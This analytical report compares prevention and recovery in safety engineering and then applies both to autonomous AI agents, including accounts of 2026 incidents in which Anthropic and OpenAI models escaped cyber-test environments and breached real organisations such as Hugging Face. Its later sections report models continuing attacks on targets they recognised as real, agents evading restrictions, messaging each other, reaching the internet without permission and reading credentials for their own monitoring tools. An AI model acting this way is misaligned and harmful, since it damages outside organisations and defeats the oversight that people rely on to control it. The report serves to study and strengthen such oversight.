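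In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) cites a rule of thumb that a safety system should respond within half the process safety time, and questions how much margin is appropriate. By that rule, the operator in the example is too slow even under good conditions. The company could automate the response or redesign the reactor to heat up more slowly.

Automation that is supposed to save time can also leave people with less of it. In the eighteen aviation incidents and accidents that Woods summarises, misbehaving automation sometimes made events move faster, and sometimes it misbehaved during busy phases of flight, when the crew had less time than expected to diagnose the problem.

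### Hazards that nobody has identified

Designers can deliberately prevent only the hazardous states that somebody has identified, but recovery can require less knowledge. If one of the three regions that host Netflix's servers stops working, engineers can send its traffic to the other two, whether the cause is a fire or a programming error. They still have to notice that something is wrong, and the other regions have to be working.

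An accident usually reveals the hazard. Hollnagel quotes the safety researchers Hale, Kirwan and Kjellén, who accept that designers cannot predict every consequence of a new technology but say that after an accident designers have "a clear responsibility" to prevent it in future designs. A company therefore needs a better reason to rely on recovery after an accident than it did before, when it may have had no choice.

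### Shared causes of failure

Recovery is of little use if whatever creates the hazard also disables the response, as the flood did at Fukushima. HSE therefore advises companies to check whether protective systems share power supplies, wiring routes, software or maintenance staff with each other or with the equipment they protect.

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can matter. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a bad batch of oil, both fail about six times in 10,000. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, report that nuclear analysts have recognised since their early probability studies that these shared-cause failures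 contribute significantly to risk. The US nuclear regulator keeps a database of such failures.

Software companies' repair tools can depend on the systems they are meant to repair. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes an outage at Meta in October 2021 in which engineers had to go into the data centres in person because their internal tools depended on the network that had failed.

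### What prevention costs

Prevention can stop useful work, as with the vehicle that must always drive slowly enough for ice. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Jim Gray's advice to keep a computer system available by installing proven hardware and software "and then leave it alone". Netflix's engineers change their software or its settings hundreds of times a day. Leaving it alone would prevent many faults, but it would also prevent them from giving customers new features.

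When losses are small, a company can compare the cost of recovery with the cost of prevention. If a fault causes ten brief outages a year at $10,000 each, a preventive measure that costs $1 million a year in delayed work is not worth it. This comparison does not work for a loss that would kill people or destroy the company, because savings in other years do not make up for it.

### Breaking software on purpose

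Large internet services meet several of these conditions, so their engineers can let parts fail and practise recovering. At Netflix, a program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours. Engineers there also run a monthly simulation of losing an entire region. Basiri and colleagues call this practice chaos engineering, and say that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were using similar techniques.

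*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix tests the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. Engineers expect people to be able to watch without it. To check, their platform makes requests to the service fail for a random 1% of users and compares how many of them start a video with how many do in another 1% whose requests work normally.

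The experiments deliberately create faults for real customers, so Netflix limits the possible harm. They run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are available to respond. Concurrent experiments together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in a region. The platform stops an experiment early if it affects customers too much. Netflix's usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, so a separate program counts successes and failures every second.

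The experiments uncovered several badly chosen time limits and some services that were more essential than their owners had intended. But for one service, the engineers had practised recovering from only one kind of failure. The service passed a test in which it returned errors, but Netflix later had an incident in which all of its servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them.

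There is reasonable evidence that chaos engineering finds weaknesses, but much less that it reduces outages. Netflix's own engineers wrote both papers, and neither compares outages before and after. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 blog posts and articles by practitioners, 32 of them from vendors' websites, to learn which ideas they consider important rather than how many outages those ideas prevent.

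### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software meant to make the service resilient.

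Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. One AWS program writes plans for what the directory should contain, and three independent copies of a second program apply them, so that if one fails, the others can continue. That night, one copy was running unusually late. It had checked that its plan was newer than the previous one, but by the time it applied the plan, the check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer plan. Another copy, which was clearing away old plans, deleted this one while it was in use. This left the directory entry empty, and none of the copies could repair it.

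Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 a.m. The outage lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 12 of its 14½ hours came after they had repaired the original fault.

Much of the delay arose in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software must hold a current "lease" on a physical machine before it can start a new virtual server there, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and the software queued more. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines.

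Another automatic safeguard then made matters worse. It tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers had to switch off this automatic removal to bring the equipment back.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) discusses "metastable" failures, in which a system stays in a bad state after the original trigger has gone, so fixing the first fault is only part of the recovery. It cites a study that classed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade as metastable.

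Most of the harm from the AWS outage was reversible. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Parametrix that US companies directly lost $500–650 million. Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones. Calling back the next day would be soon enough for someone chasing a parcel but not for someone reporting a gas leak.

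More practice might not have exposed the lease problem, because it arose from the number of machines that needed a lease at once. An experiment limited to 5% of traffic, like Netflix's, could easily miss a failure that appears only at full scale.

Preventing the hazardous state might have been simpler. A rule that the directory entry for a running service must never be empty would have blocked it, even if nobody had foreseen how two copies of a program could interfere with each other. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and AWS would have needed similar rules for many other states.

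AWS promised measures for both prevention and recovery. It would correct the timing fault and add protection against incorrect directory plans. It would also test the recovery of leases, slow incoming work when queues grow, and limit how much equipment the automatic safeguard can remove. That limit is a safety constraint on a recovery system, since recovery systems can themselves cause harm.

### Plants that cannot practise on the real thing

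A chemical company cannot let a vessel overheat to find out whether its staff would cope, so it has to test alarms and valves separately, run drills and rely more on prevention. HSE describes trips as well as interlocks. A trip detects that a plant has gone beyond its safe limits and brings it back, so it is a means of recovery before a loss. HSE says that even very reliable automatic protection does not remove the need to consider inherently safer design.

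The regulator is also cautious about recovery that depends on people. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires a company that claims an alarm and the operator who responds to it reduce a risk more than tenfold to treat them together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip.

Whether recovery is enough depends more on the particular loss than on the industry. A nuclear plant can tolerate the failure of one pump if it has a spare, whereas an internet company that deletes the only copy of a customer's photographs cannot get them back.

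### How each strategy can weaken the other

Good recovery may tempt people to take more risks. If a new alarm cuts the share of hazardous states that go unrecovered from 10% to 1%, but managers then run the plant so close to its limits that it enters those states ten times as often, the plant is no safer. The overconfidence that Leveson warns about could have this effect, but she gives no figures. The case of the Therac-25 operator in Tyler, who was used to harmless interruptions, fits this pattern, but a few such cases cannot show how common the effect is. Successful prevention could produce the same overconfidence, because it also leads to long periods without losses.

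Strict prevention has a different side effect, which is that people get less practice at recovery and recovery equipment is used less often, so its faults can stay hidden for longer. Suppose a safety valve has a 2% chance of jamming each year, and nobody can tell until it has to open. If engineers test it every year, it will be jammed about 1% of the time on average. If they test it every ten years, that rises to about 9%. Frequent use would soon reveal the fault, but a plant that rarely needs the valve depends on tests.

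The evidence about software and people is thinner. Basiri and colleagues say that Netflix's engineers had less confidence in backup responses because they ran less often than normal ones, and that this was a main reason for building the test platform. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) argues that injecting faults keeps a program's recovery mechanisms in use and makes engineers take them seriously. Neither paper measures how quickly the ability to recover declines without practice.

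Prevention can still reduce losses even if operators become much worse at recovery. Suppose the plant with ten hazardous states a year cuts them to one in ten years, but its operators forget everything they knew about recovery. Every hazardous state now leads to a loss, so the plant has one loss in ten years, the same as before. If the operators keep half their former success rate, it has about one in twenty years. Better recovery could still increase losses, because people who trust it might enter the hazardous state more often, and the calculation puts no limit on that increase.

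## What do these methods find when they are applied to autonomous AI?

AI companies now let AI agents work on the companies' own software. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running commands. Agents change some of the code that companies use to train, test and monitor AI models, so an agent's mistake may weaken the checks meant to catch it.

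Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from both schools to such an agent, using STPA, FRAM and a relative of STPA called STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis). They analysed an imaginary company based on material published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on Californian and European law. They gave this company the safeguards the sources describe, including automated monitoring, human review of new code and limits on what the agent can run, and asked what could still go wrong.

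They did not try to estimate probabilities because no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no accident rate to start from. They also rejected fault trees, which need a triggering event that a gradual loss of control may not have.

They define "loss of control" as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This is a hazardous state under Leveson's definition, because the harm has not happened yet. But they also list loss of human control over the company's code as a loss. Regaining control therefore counts as recovery before a loss under their definition, but after one under their list.

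### Rules without a named owner

Analysts use STECA on a system that exists only as a written concept. They list every controller, command and source of feedback in the description, then record what the system would need but the description leaves out. AI companies do not publish such a description in one document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

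The sources explain in some detail how companies monitor agents and review their code, but much less about who sets the rules. Four tasks had no named owner:

- deciding which sensitive systems the agent may use
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model that the company no longer trusts
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The sources also describe a list of commands that an agent may run without approval, but not who decides what goes on it. If engineers keep adding commands, a reviewer who checks one change at a time may never notice how long the list has become.

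Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer can allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody has a matching power to cut back its use. Their own table weakens this finding because it lists decisions about restricting deployment among the safety officer's responsibilities. A clearer gap is that the sources name nobody who can pause a model already in use. In an emergency, staff could lose time finding out who has that power.

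These are gaps in the public record. A company may well have someone who can pause a model and not mention it, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but an outsider has no way to check.

### Stop commands that come too late

For the STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent takes commands from the other two and controls the company's code. They identified eight hazardous states and wrote three requirements for each, which correspond to the three places where people can act against an accident. Three of the eight are:

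| Hazardous state | Stay out of it | Leave it before a loss | Recover after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has more access than its task needs | Give it the minimum access for each task | Detect the extra access and remove it before the agent uses it | Undo what the agent did with it, including any accounts it created |
| The agent acts faster than people can detect and stop a problem | Keep detection and response faster than any action that affects safety | Slow the agent down or hold its output until the overseers catch up | Stop the agent, check everything it did and redesign the system |
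| Other systems depend on the agent so much that nobody can safely shut it down | Avoid creating such dependencies | Restore the ability to shut it down before it continues | Cut it off by other means, such as isolating it from the network |

One unsafe command they found is a stop command that the safety team sends after the agent has produced a harmful change. The team may have made the right decision and the command may work perfectly, but it comes too late because an alert waited in a queue or company procedure required more approvals. By then, automated systems may already have passed the change on.

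Carlucci and colleagues report that a person may review a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, and that some tasks last for hours or a whole day. If an agent makes a harmful change in the first minute of an eight-hour task, the reviewer might not see it until about eight and a half hours later. If the agent acts every ten seconds (an assumed rate), it would have taken nearly 2,900 actions by then.

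Other safeguards can act sooner. Automatic filters block some risky actions at once, and a person normally reviews code before it is added to the shared codebase. But code review does not help if the agent runs a command that immediately deletes a database. The company has to prevent such commands, for example by denying the agent access or requiring approval first.

Other parts of the analysis are too vague to guide a design. For example, one unsafe action it lists is that the agent "writes code containing security vulnerabilities, backdoors, or other harmful content". In Thomas's method for train doors, analysts specify the exact conditions in which a command is dangerous, but this entry gives no conditions.

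Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026) propose a more precise method in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They would use STPA to find the hazards in an agent's work, then turn the results into enforceable limits on where data can go and the order in which the agent can use its tools. For example, an agent that has opened customer records might lose the ability to send email outside the company. A separate program could enforce this rule without working out why the agent was trying to send the email. As with the radiation machine, the rule would block only the paths that somebody had thought of, so the agent might still be able to copy the records to a public web page.

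### Safeguards that weaken together

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to ask what could go wrong even if every control worked as designed. They modelled four main activities: the developer's work, the agent's work, the review and merging of code, and monitoring. Two background activities supply the computers and set the rules.

The same policies govern all four main activities, so the same pressures can weaken all four. Over several months, staff may make decisions that can each be reasonable alone, such as granting exceptions to the agent's restrictions, removing alerts that have never caught anything, and leaving the review rules unchanged while the agent writes more and more code.

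Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes. All three will miss one harmful change in 1,000. If each check's miss rate triples to 30%, all three will miss 27 in 1,000, which is 27 times as many. All three would miss even more if the checks were not independent, and they may not be when the agent, its monitor and the automated code reviewer are all language models with similar blind spots.

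This gradual weakening closely resembles Leveson's account of how safety controls eroded at NASA, so people outside resilience engineering would look for it too. The FRAM diagram is useful because it shows which safeguards depend on the same policies.

In a second pattern, the agent's behaviour may change suddenly when a company upgrades the model, while its monitors are still set up for the old model.

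The third pattern is slower and harder to notice. The agent reads the existing code to learn how to do each task, then adds new code and tests. If it tends to consider a certain security check unnecessary, more and more of the code will lack that check. Eventually the tests may no longer cover it, and a reviewer who compares new code with old will see nothing unusual.

In the last pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before reading the code itself. The reviewer may then look for confirmation that the code does what the agent intended, and fail to ask whether the intention was sound. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this cheaply by having some reviewers read the code first and others the explanation first, then comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

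They discarded two other patterns. One, in which the agent leaked information through side effects of its work, was unrealistic given the company's safeguards. The other turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem.

### An analysis without inside access

Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these hazards occurs at a real company. They worked only from public documents, whereas FRAM is meant for people who can observe the work. They did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often each might arise or how much harm it would do. They accept that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

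To check whether safeguards are weakening, an auditor would need to track the company's internal figures over time. Useful figures include the delay between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because the full figures could help an attacker.

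They conclude that tests of the AI model alone would not have produced their findings. This is clearly right about the missing owners, because no test of a model can reveal who is allowed to switch it off. It is less clear that they needed these particular methods, because they did not compare their results with what experienced security engineers would have found, and the companies had already disclosed some of the weaknesses, including gaps in their monitoring. The same team used all three methods, so the study cannot show whether Leveson's approach or Hollnagel's finds more.

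A language model helped with each analysis. For STPA, it produced about 250 accident scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second copy of the model grouped them into about 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model this way may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools of this kind. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. Either could mislead a safety team about the system it is analysing.

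### Sorting the causes of loss of control

Some researchers use "loss of control" to mean a sudden escape by a very powerful AI, while others use it to mean a society slowly becoming dependent on AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to bring these concerns into one framework. They start with a simple control loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI, and sort the possible causes of loss of control by the part of the loop that goes wrong.

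| Part of the loop | Example |
|---|---|
| How the controller decides | A company knows that it should switch the AI off but depends on it too much to do so |
| The controller's process model | The AI behaves well in tests but pursues other goals in use, so the company misjudges it |
| The system under control | The AI gives its goals the wrong priorities and ignores commands that conflict with them |
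| Commands and feedback | The AI manipulates the login system so that it rejects the real controller as an impostor |

The table links each cause to the characteristics of AI behind it, such as deception or speed. If an AI acts much faster than its overseers, they may have to predict its actions instead of reacting to them, and their predictions may be poor. Somebody investigating a particular system can start with a hazard and trace its causes. The table also lets a regulator who is worried about deception look up where it could do harm.

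Barrett and colleagues tried the framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI to look for bomb threats in private chats. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, staff add a keyword to the AI's instructions, which unexpectedly makes it worse at detecting threats in general. Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to use, but a test on an imaginary system cannot show whether the framework finds faults that matter in real ones.

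The framework leaves out several situations that worry AI researchers, including groups of interacting agents and AI systems that change their own training. It also leaves out company management and regulators, which Carlucci and colleagues partly cover.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the framework would work for an AI much more capable than people. They note in its favour that analysts have applied STPA to organisations, where one chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since an AI may be much faster and able to deceive on a much larger scale. Employees can also quit, testify against one another or go to prison, and managers rely on this more than a control diagram shows.

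Even if people could not control such an AI at all, an analysis might be useful because it could persuade designers not to build it. But a deceptive AI could lead the analysts to believe their controls were working.

### Can STAMP be carried over to AI?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high AUC does not make a system safe, for much the same reason that a reliable valve does not make a chemical plant safe. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories. The title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars.

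One example is a model that American health organisations used to decide which patients should get extra care. It judged how ill patients were by the past cost of their care. Black patients spent far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. A model that predicted costs more accurately would have had the same problem.

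Kroll and colleagues consider STAMP a promising way to find such dangers, but have three doubts about applying it to AI. The first is that developers often specify an AI system through examples instead of written rules. An engineer can read a train door controller's program to see whether it accounts for a person in the doorway, but nobody can read a large neural network this way. Thomas could also list all 16 combinations of conditions for the doors, whereas an agent's behaviour may depend on any sentence in any file it reads.

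This makes it harder to explain why an agent might do something dangerous, which is the last step of STPA. It is less of an obstacle to the earlier steps. An analyst does not need to understand a neural network to see that an agent should not be able to delete the company's backups.

Their second doubt is that some harms may lose their meaning when analysts translate them into engineering terms. For example, "The system treats patients unfairly" could become a limit on the difference between two groups' error rates. The system could stay within that limit and still treat patients in ways that they and their doctors consider unfair.

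The third is that people may mistake a completed analysis, especially a detailed one, for proof of safety. Staff at the US nuclear regulator had a similar worry about STPA. The risk is greater for AI because companies replace their models so often that a thorough-looking analysis of last year's agent may be wrong about this year's.

### When the agent can change its own controls

FRAM analysts normally assume that machines vary little and people vary a lot. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption, because an AI agent may do the same task well one day and badly the next. It varies as much as a person does, but works at the speed and scale of a machine. They suggest that FRAM may need a new category for activities that are neither human nor traditionally technological.

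FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that gets round a restriction to finish its task may still fit this description, like a nurse who keeps a private stash of medicine. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported agents that disguised commands, split them into pieces or called other copies of themselves to get past restrictions. This behaviour alone does not show that an agent wants to escape oversight. But the FRAM analysis would no longer apply if an agent deliberately worked against its controls.

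In the earlier calculation, three checks together miss one harmful change in 1,000, which protects a company fairly well against an agent that makes occasional random mistakes. But an agent that was trying to get a harmful change through could keep trying. If failed attempts raised no alarm and each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the agent would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts, and it could do better by learning from each failure. The company would therefore have to treat blocked attempts as a warning and stop the agent after a few of them.

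STPA can cover an agent that deceives people, since false feedback is one of the causes analysts look for. An agent that may be able to alter the control structure itself is a harder problem. Unlike a chemical reactor, a coding agent might rewrite the software that monitors it. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents can read the code of their own safeguards and might try to change it. An agent can also influence its overseers through what it tells them, and Barrett and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI could end up controlling the people meant to control it.

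An analyst can add these routes to the STPA diagram as extra arrows. Similarly, Carlucci and colleagues' list of hazardous states includes an AI's influence over the tests and tools that people use to evaluate it. But a capable agent may find a route that the analyst missed. The safest response is prevention in Kletz's sense, which here means removing as many routes as possible so that the agent has less access to misuse. For instance, the monitoring software can be kept on a separate system where the agent has no write access.

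### Working with people when plans fail

Woods worries more about an agent that confidently does the wrong thing than about one that rebels. In slides from December 2025, he recalls a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it may do what would be right in a situation that does not exist. Leveson would call this a wrong process model, which is also what happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker call such systems "strong and wrong", and their mistakes do more damage as people give them more power.

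Woods argues that developers should design agents to work with people when something disrupts the plan, and then test whether the agents can do so. Testers would interrupt work that people and agents were doing together, then examine how well the group coordinated and whether it could resume work while the effects of the disruption lingered. In most tests of AI models, by contrast, a model works through tasks alone.

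Woods also wants people to be able to see what a group of agents will do next. A pilot who knows the autopilot is about to turn can stop it beforehand. Woods has examples of displays that show what comes next, but says developers still lack tools to build them for large systems. He thinks the agents should adapt before they run out of capacity, as he recommends for people and organisations in his theory of graceful extensibility.

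Woods mentions a study in which AI assistance helped people on some problems and did harm on others, depending on the difficulty of the problem. The AI's explanations did not improve the combined results of the people and the AI. This finding fits Carlucci and colleagues' concern that an agent's explanation can mislead a reviewer, although it does not show that reviewers trusted the explanations too much.

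Bai and Ding (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, ran a test close to the kind that Woods recommends. They put agents based on two AI models through 120 simulated runs of healthcare work, with light, medium or heavy disruption. As disruptions accumulated, the agents solved fewer problems by themselves and depended more on people. The agents reported a growing workload in structured reports but seldom mentioned strain in their ordinary written replies.

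The difference matters to the people who work with the agents, even though these reports are not evidence that the agents felt anything. A nurse who read only the replies could miss signs that an agent was struggling, just as the pilots of an icing aircraft could not see how hard the autopilot was working. The agents' growing need for help could also be a problem. Asking a person is often the safe choice, but in a real hospital the same disruption would probably be keeping the staff busy too. If ten agents asked for help at once, the staff might approve requests without reading them properly. A hospital that relies on people to help its agents therefore has to plan for how many requests those people can handle during a disruption.

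## What did the AI testing incidents of 2026 show about prevention and recovery?

By the end of July 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got beyond their test environments and broken into the computer systems of real organisations. Researchers now had real incidents to study, whereas Carlucci and colleagues had to imagine a company and Bai and Ding had to simulate a hospital.

Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computers. They run these tests before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of data. The testers switch off some of the usual safeguards, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack anything. Other people's computers are then safe only if the model can't reach them or refrains from attacking them.

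The dates, numbers and technical findings below come mostly from the two companies. Neither used STAMP to explain what happened, so the analysis in terms of hazardous states, process models and safety constraints is an interpretation of their accounts.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The reviewers found three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. Each time, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

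The hazardous state was that a model with instructions to break into computers could reach computers outside the exercise. It existed as soon as a run started with the connection open, before the model did anything. A loss also required unfavourable conditions, just as a gas release harms a town only if the wind blows towards it. In two of the three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its practice target and looked for another one. One of the fictional targets also had the same name as a real company.

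Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate understates the danger of an open connection because the review covered every run in which a connection seemed possible, including runs that may not have had one.

Staff at both companies had a wrong process model. They thought the test environment was sealed, and they told the AI models so in their instructions. They could have corrected this mistake by testing the connection before each run, or found it in the transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, the model eventually wrote that its target was real, and it carried on attacking. Anthropic had this information but had not looked at it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had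 finished.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents within a day.

The fastest response came from outside both companies. When one of the models published harmful software on a public site, the site's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

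In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while collecting records for a planned investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

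In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It based this judgment mainly on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

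Its new assessment named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model disregarded or misread evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task.

The best evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, mentioned possible harm more often when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

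A third model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, and in July Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted the model, it continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

If wrong information had been the only problem, better information should have changed what Mythos 5 did in these experiments. A controller can give an unsafe command because its process model is wrong or because it makes bad decisions from a correct one, so an STPA analyst looks for both causes. Clearer instructions help correct a wrong process model but may do little about bad decisions.

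Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. This is a strong argument for prevention, because isolation protects other people whichever explanation of the model's behaviour is right. The protective circuits on the Therac-20 similarly protected patients from a software error that nobody had yet found.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Testers who leave the connection open have to rely on the model's restraint or on stopping it in time, and neither prevented these effects in those 9 runs.

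### OpenAI's restart

OpenAI's incident involved many agents that were supposed to work separately. They had access to a shared internal service that supplied them with software. The main events, from the August technical report by OpenAI, were:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
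| 27 June | Set off a security alert | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Security staff took it offline and blocked the weakness they had found |
| 7 July | Resumed their tests | The leaders of the response did not know how significant the messages were |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
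| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 16 July | Remained active in OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Set off another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the attack to its own models |

People at OpenAI had seen the most important signs weeks before the intrusion. In May, the team knew that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and in June the on-call staff knew about the messages. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message exchange or what it meant. They apparently saw a security hole and a broken service, so they fixed both. In Leveson's terms, the feedback existed at one level of the control structure but did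 not reach the level that decided to restart.

The right decision in June was less obvious at the time than it is now. A test of hacking is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the staff may have thought the test was working as intended. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

The July repair went well by the usual measures, but the agents found another way out about a day after testing resumed. Responders had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours after opening a security incident, and the agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The agents could still, however, use a shared service that had its own internet access, and no monitor was reading their reasoning during these tests.

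The agents were out of the hazardous state while the service was offline and the tests were stopped, but the restart put them back into it. OpenAI had restored the service without removing the hazard, and a manager who judged the response only by how long the outage lasted would have called it a success. In the AWS outage of 2025, by contrast, engineers repaired the original fault long before they restored normal service.

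An STPA analyst would treat "resume testing" as a command that is unsafe whenever the agents can still reach systems outside the test. Before giving that command, somebody would need to know which way out the agents had used and why they had been looking for one. After the July outage, that meant asking the people who had seen the earlier signs. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues had found a similar gap in the companies' public documents, which named nobody with the power to pause a model already in use.

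The agents had also affected outsiders before the July intrusion. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the later attack, but a minor loss had already occurred by the time of the outage.

### Recovery at Hugging Face

Hugging Face did much better at recovery than either AI company. Its own monitoring caught the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

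The security team had to improvise to analyse the attack. The news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the team first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the providers' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team then ran a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai on its own computers and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) also points out that an American company used a Chinese model for its defence.

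This fits Woods's idea of graceful extensibility, because the team extended its capacity with a tool it had not originally planned to use. It could do so only because the model was available and the company had computers that could run it. The filters, a preventive measure at one company, also hindered recovery at another.

Before Hugging Face recovered, the agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Recovery can include replacing stolen passwords, but it can't undo the copying of files.

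Hugging Face also had no way to stop the agents at their source. After 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the security tool that raised the alarm that day. If the agents had used them to disable the tool, OpenAI could have lost one of its means of detecting the intrusion while it was still under way.

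The time of full recovery therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Hugging Face had contained the attack on its own servers by 16 July, but in the larger system that includes both companies, the hazardous state continued until OpenAI stopped the agents.

The two companies learned of their connection almost by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

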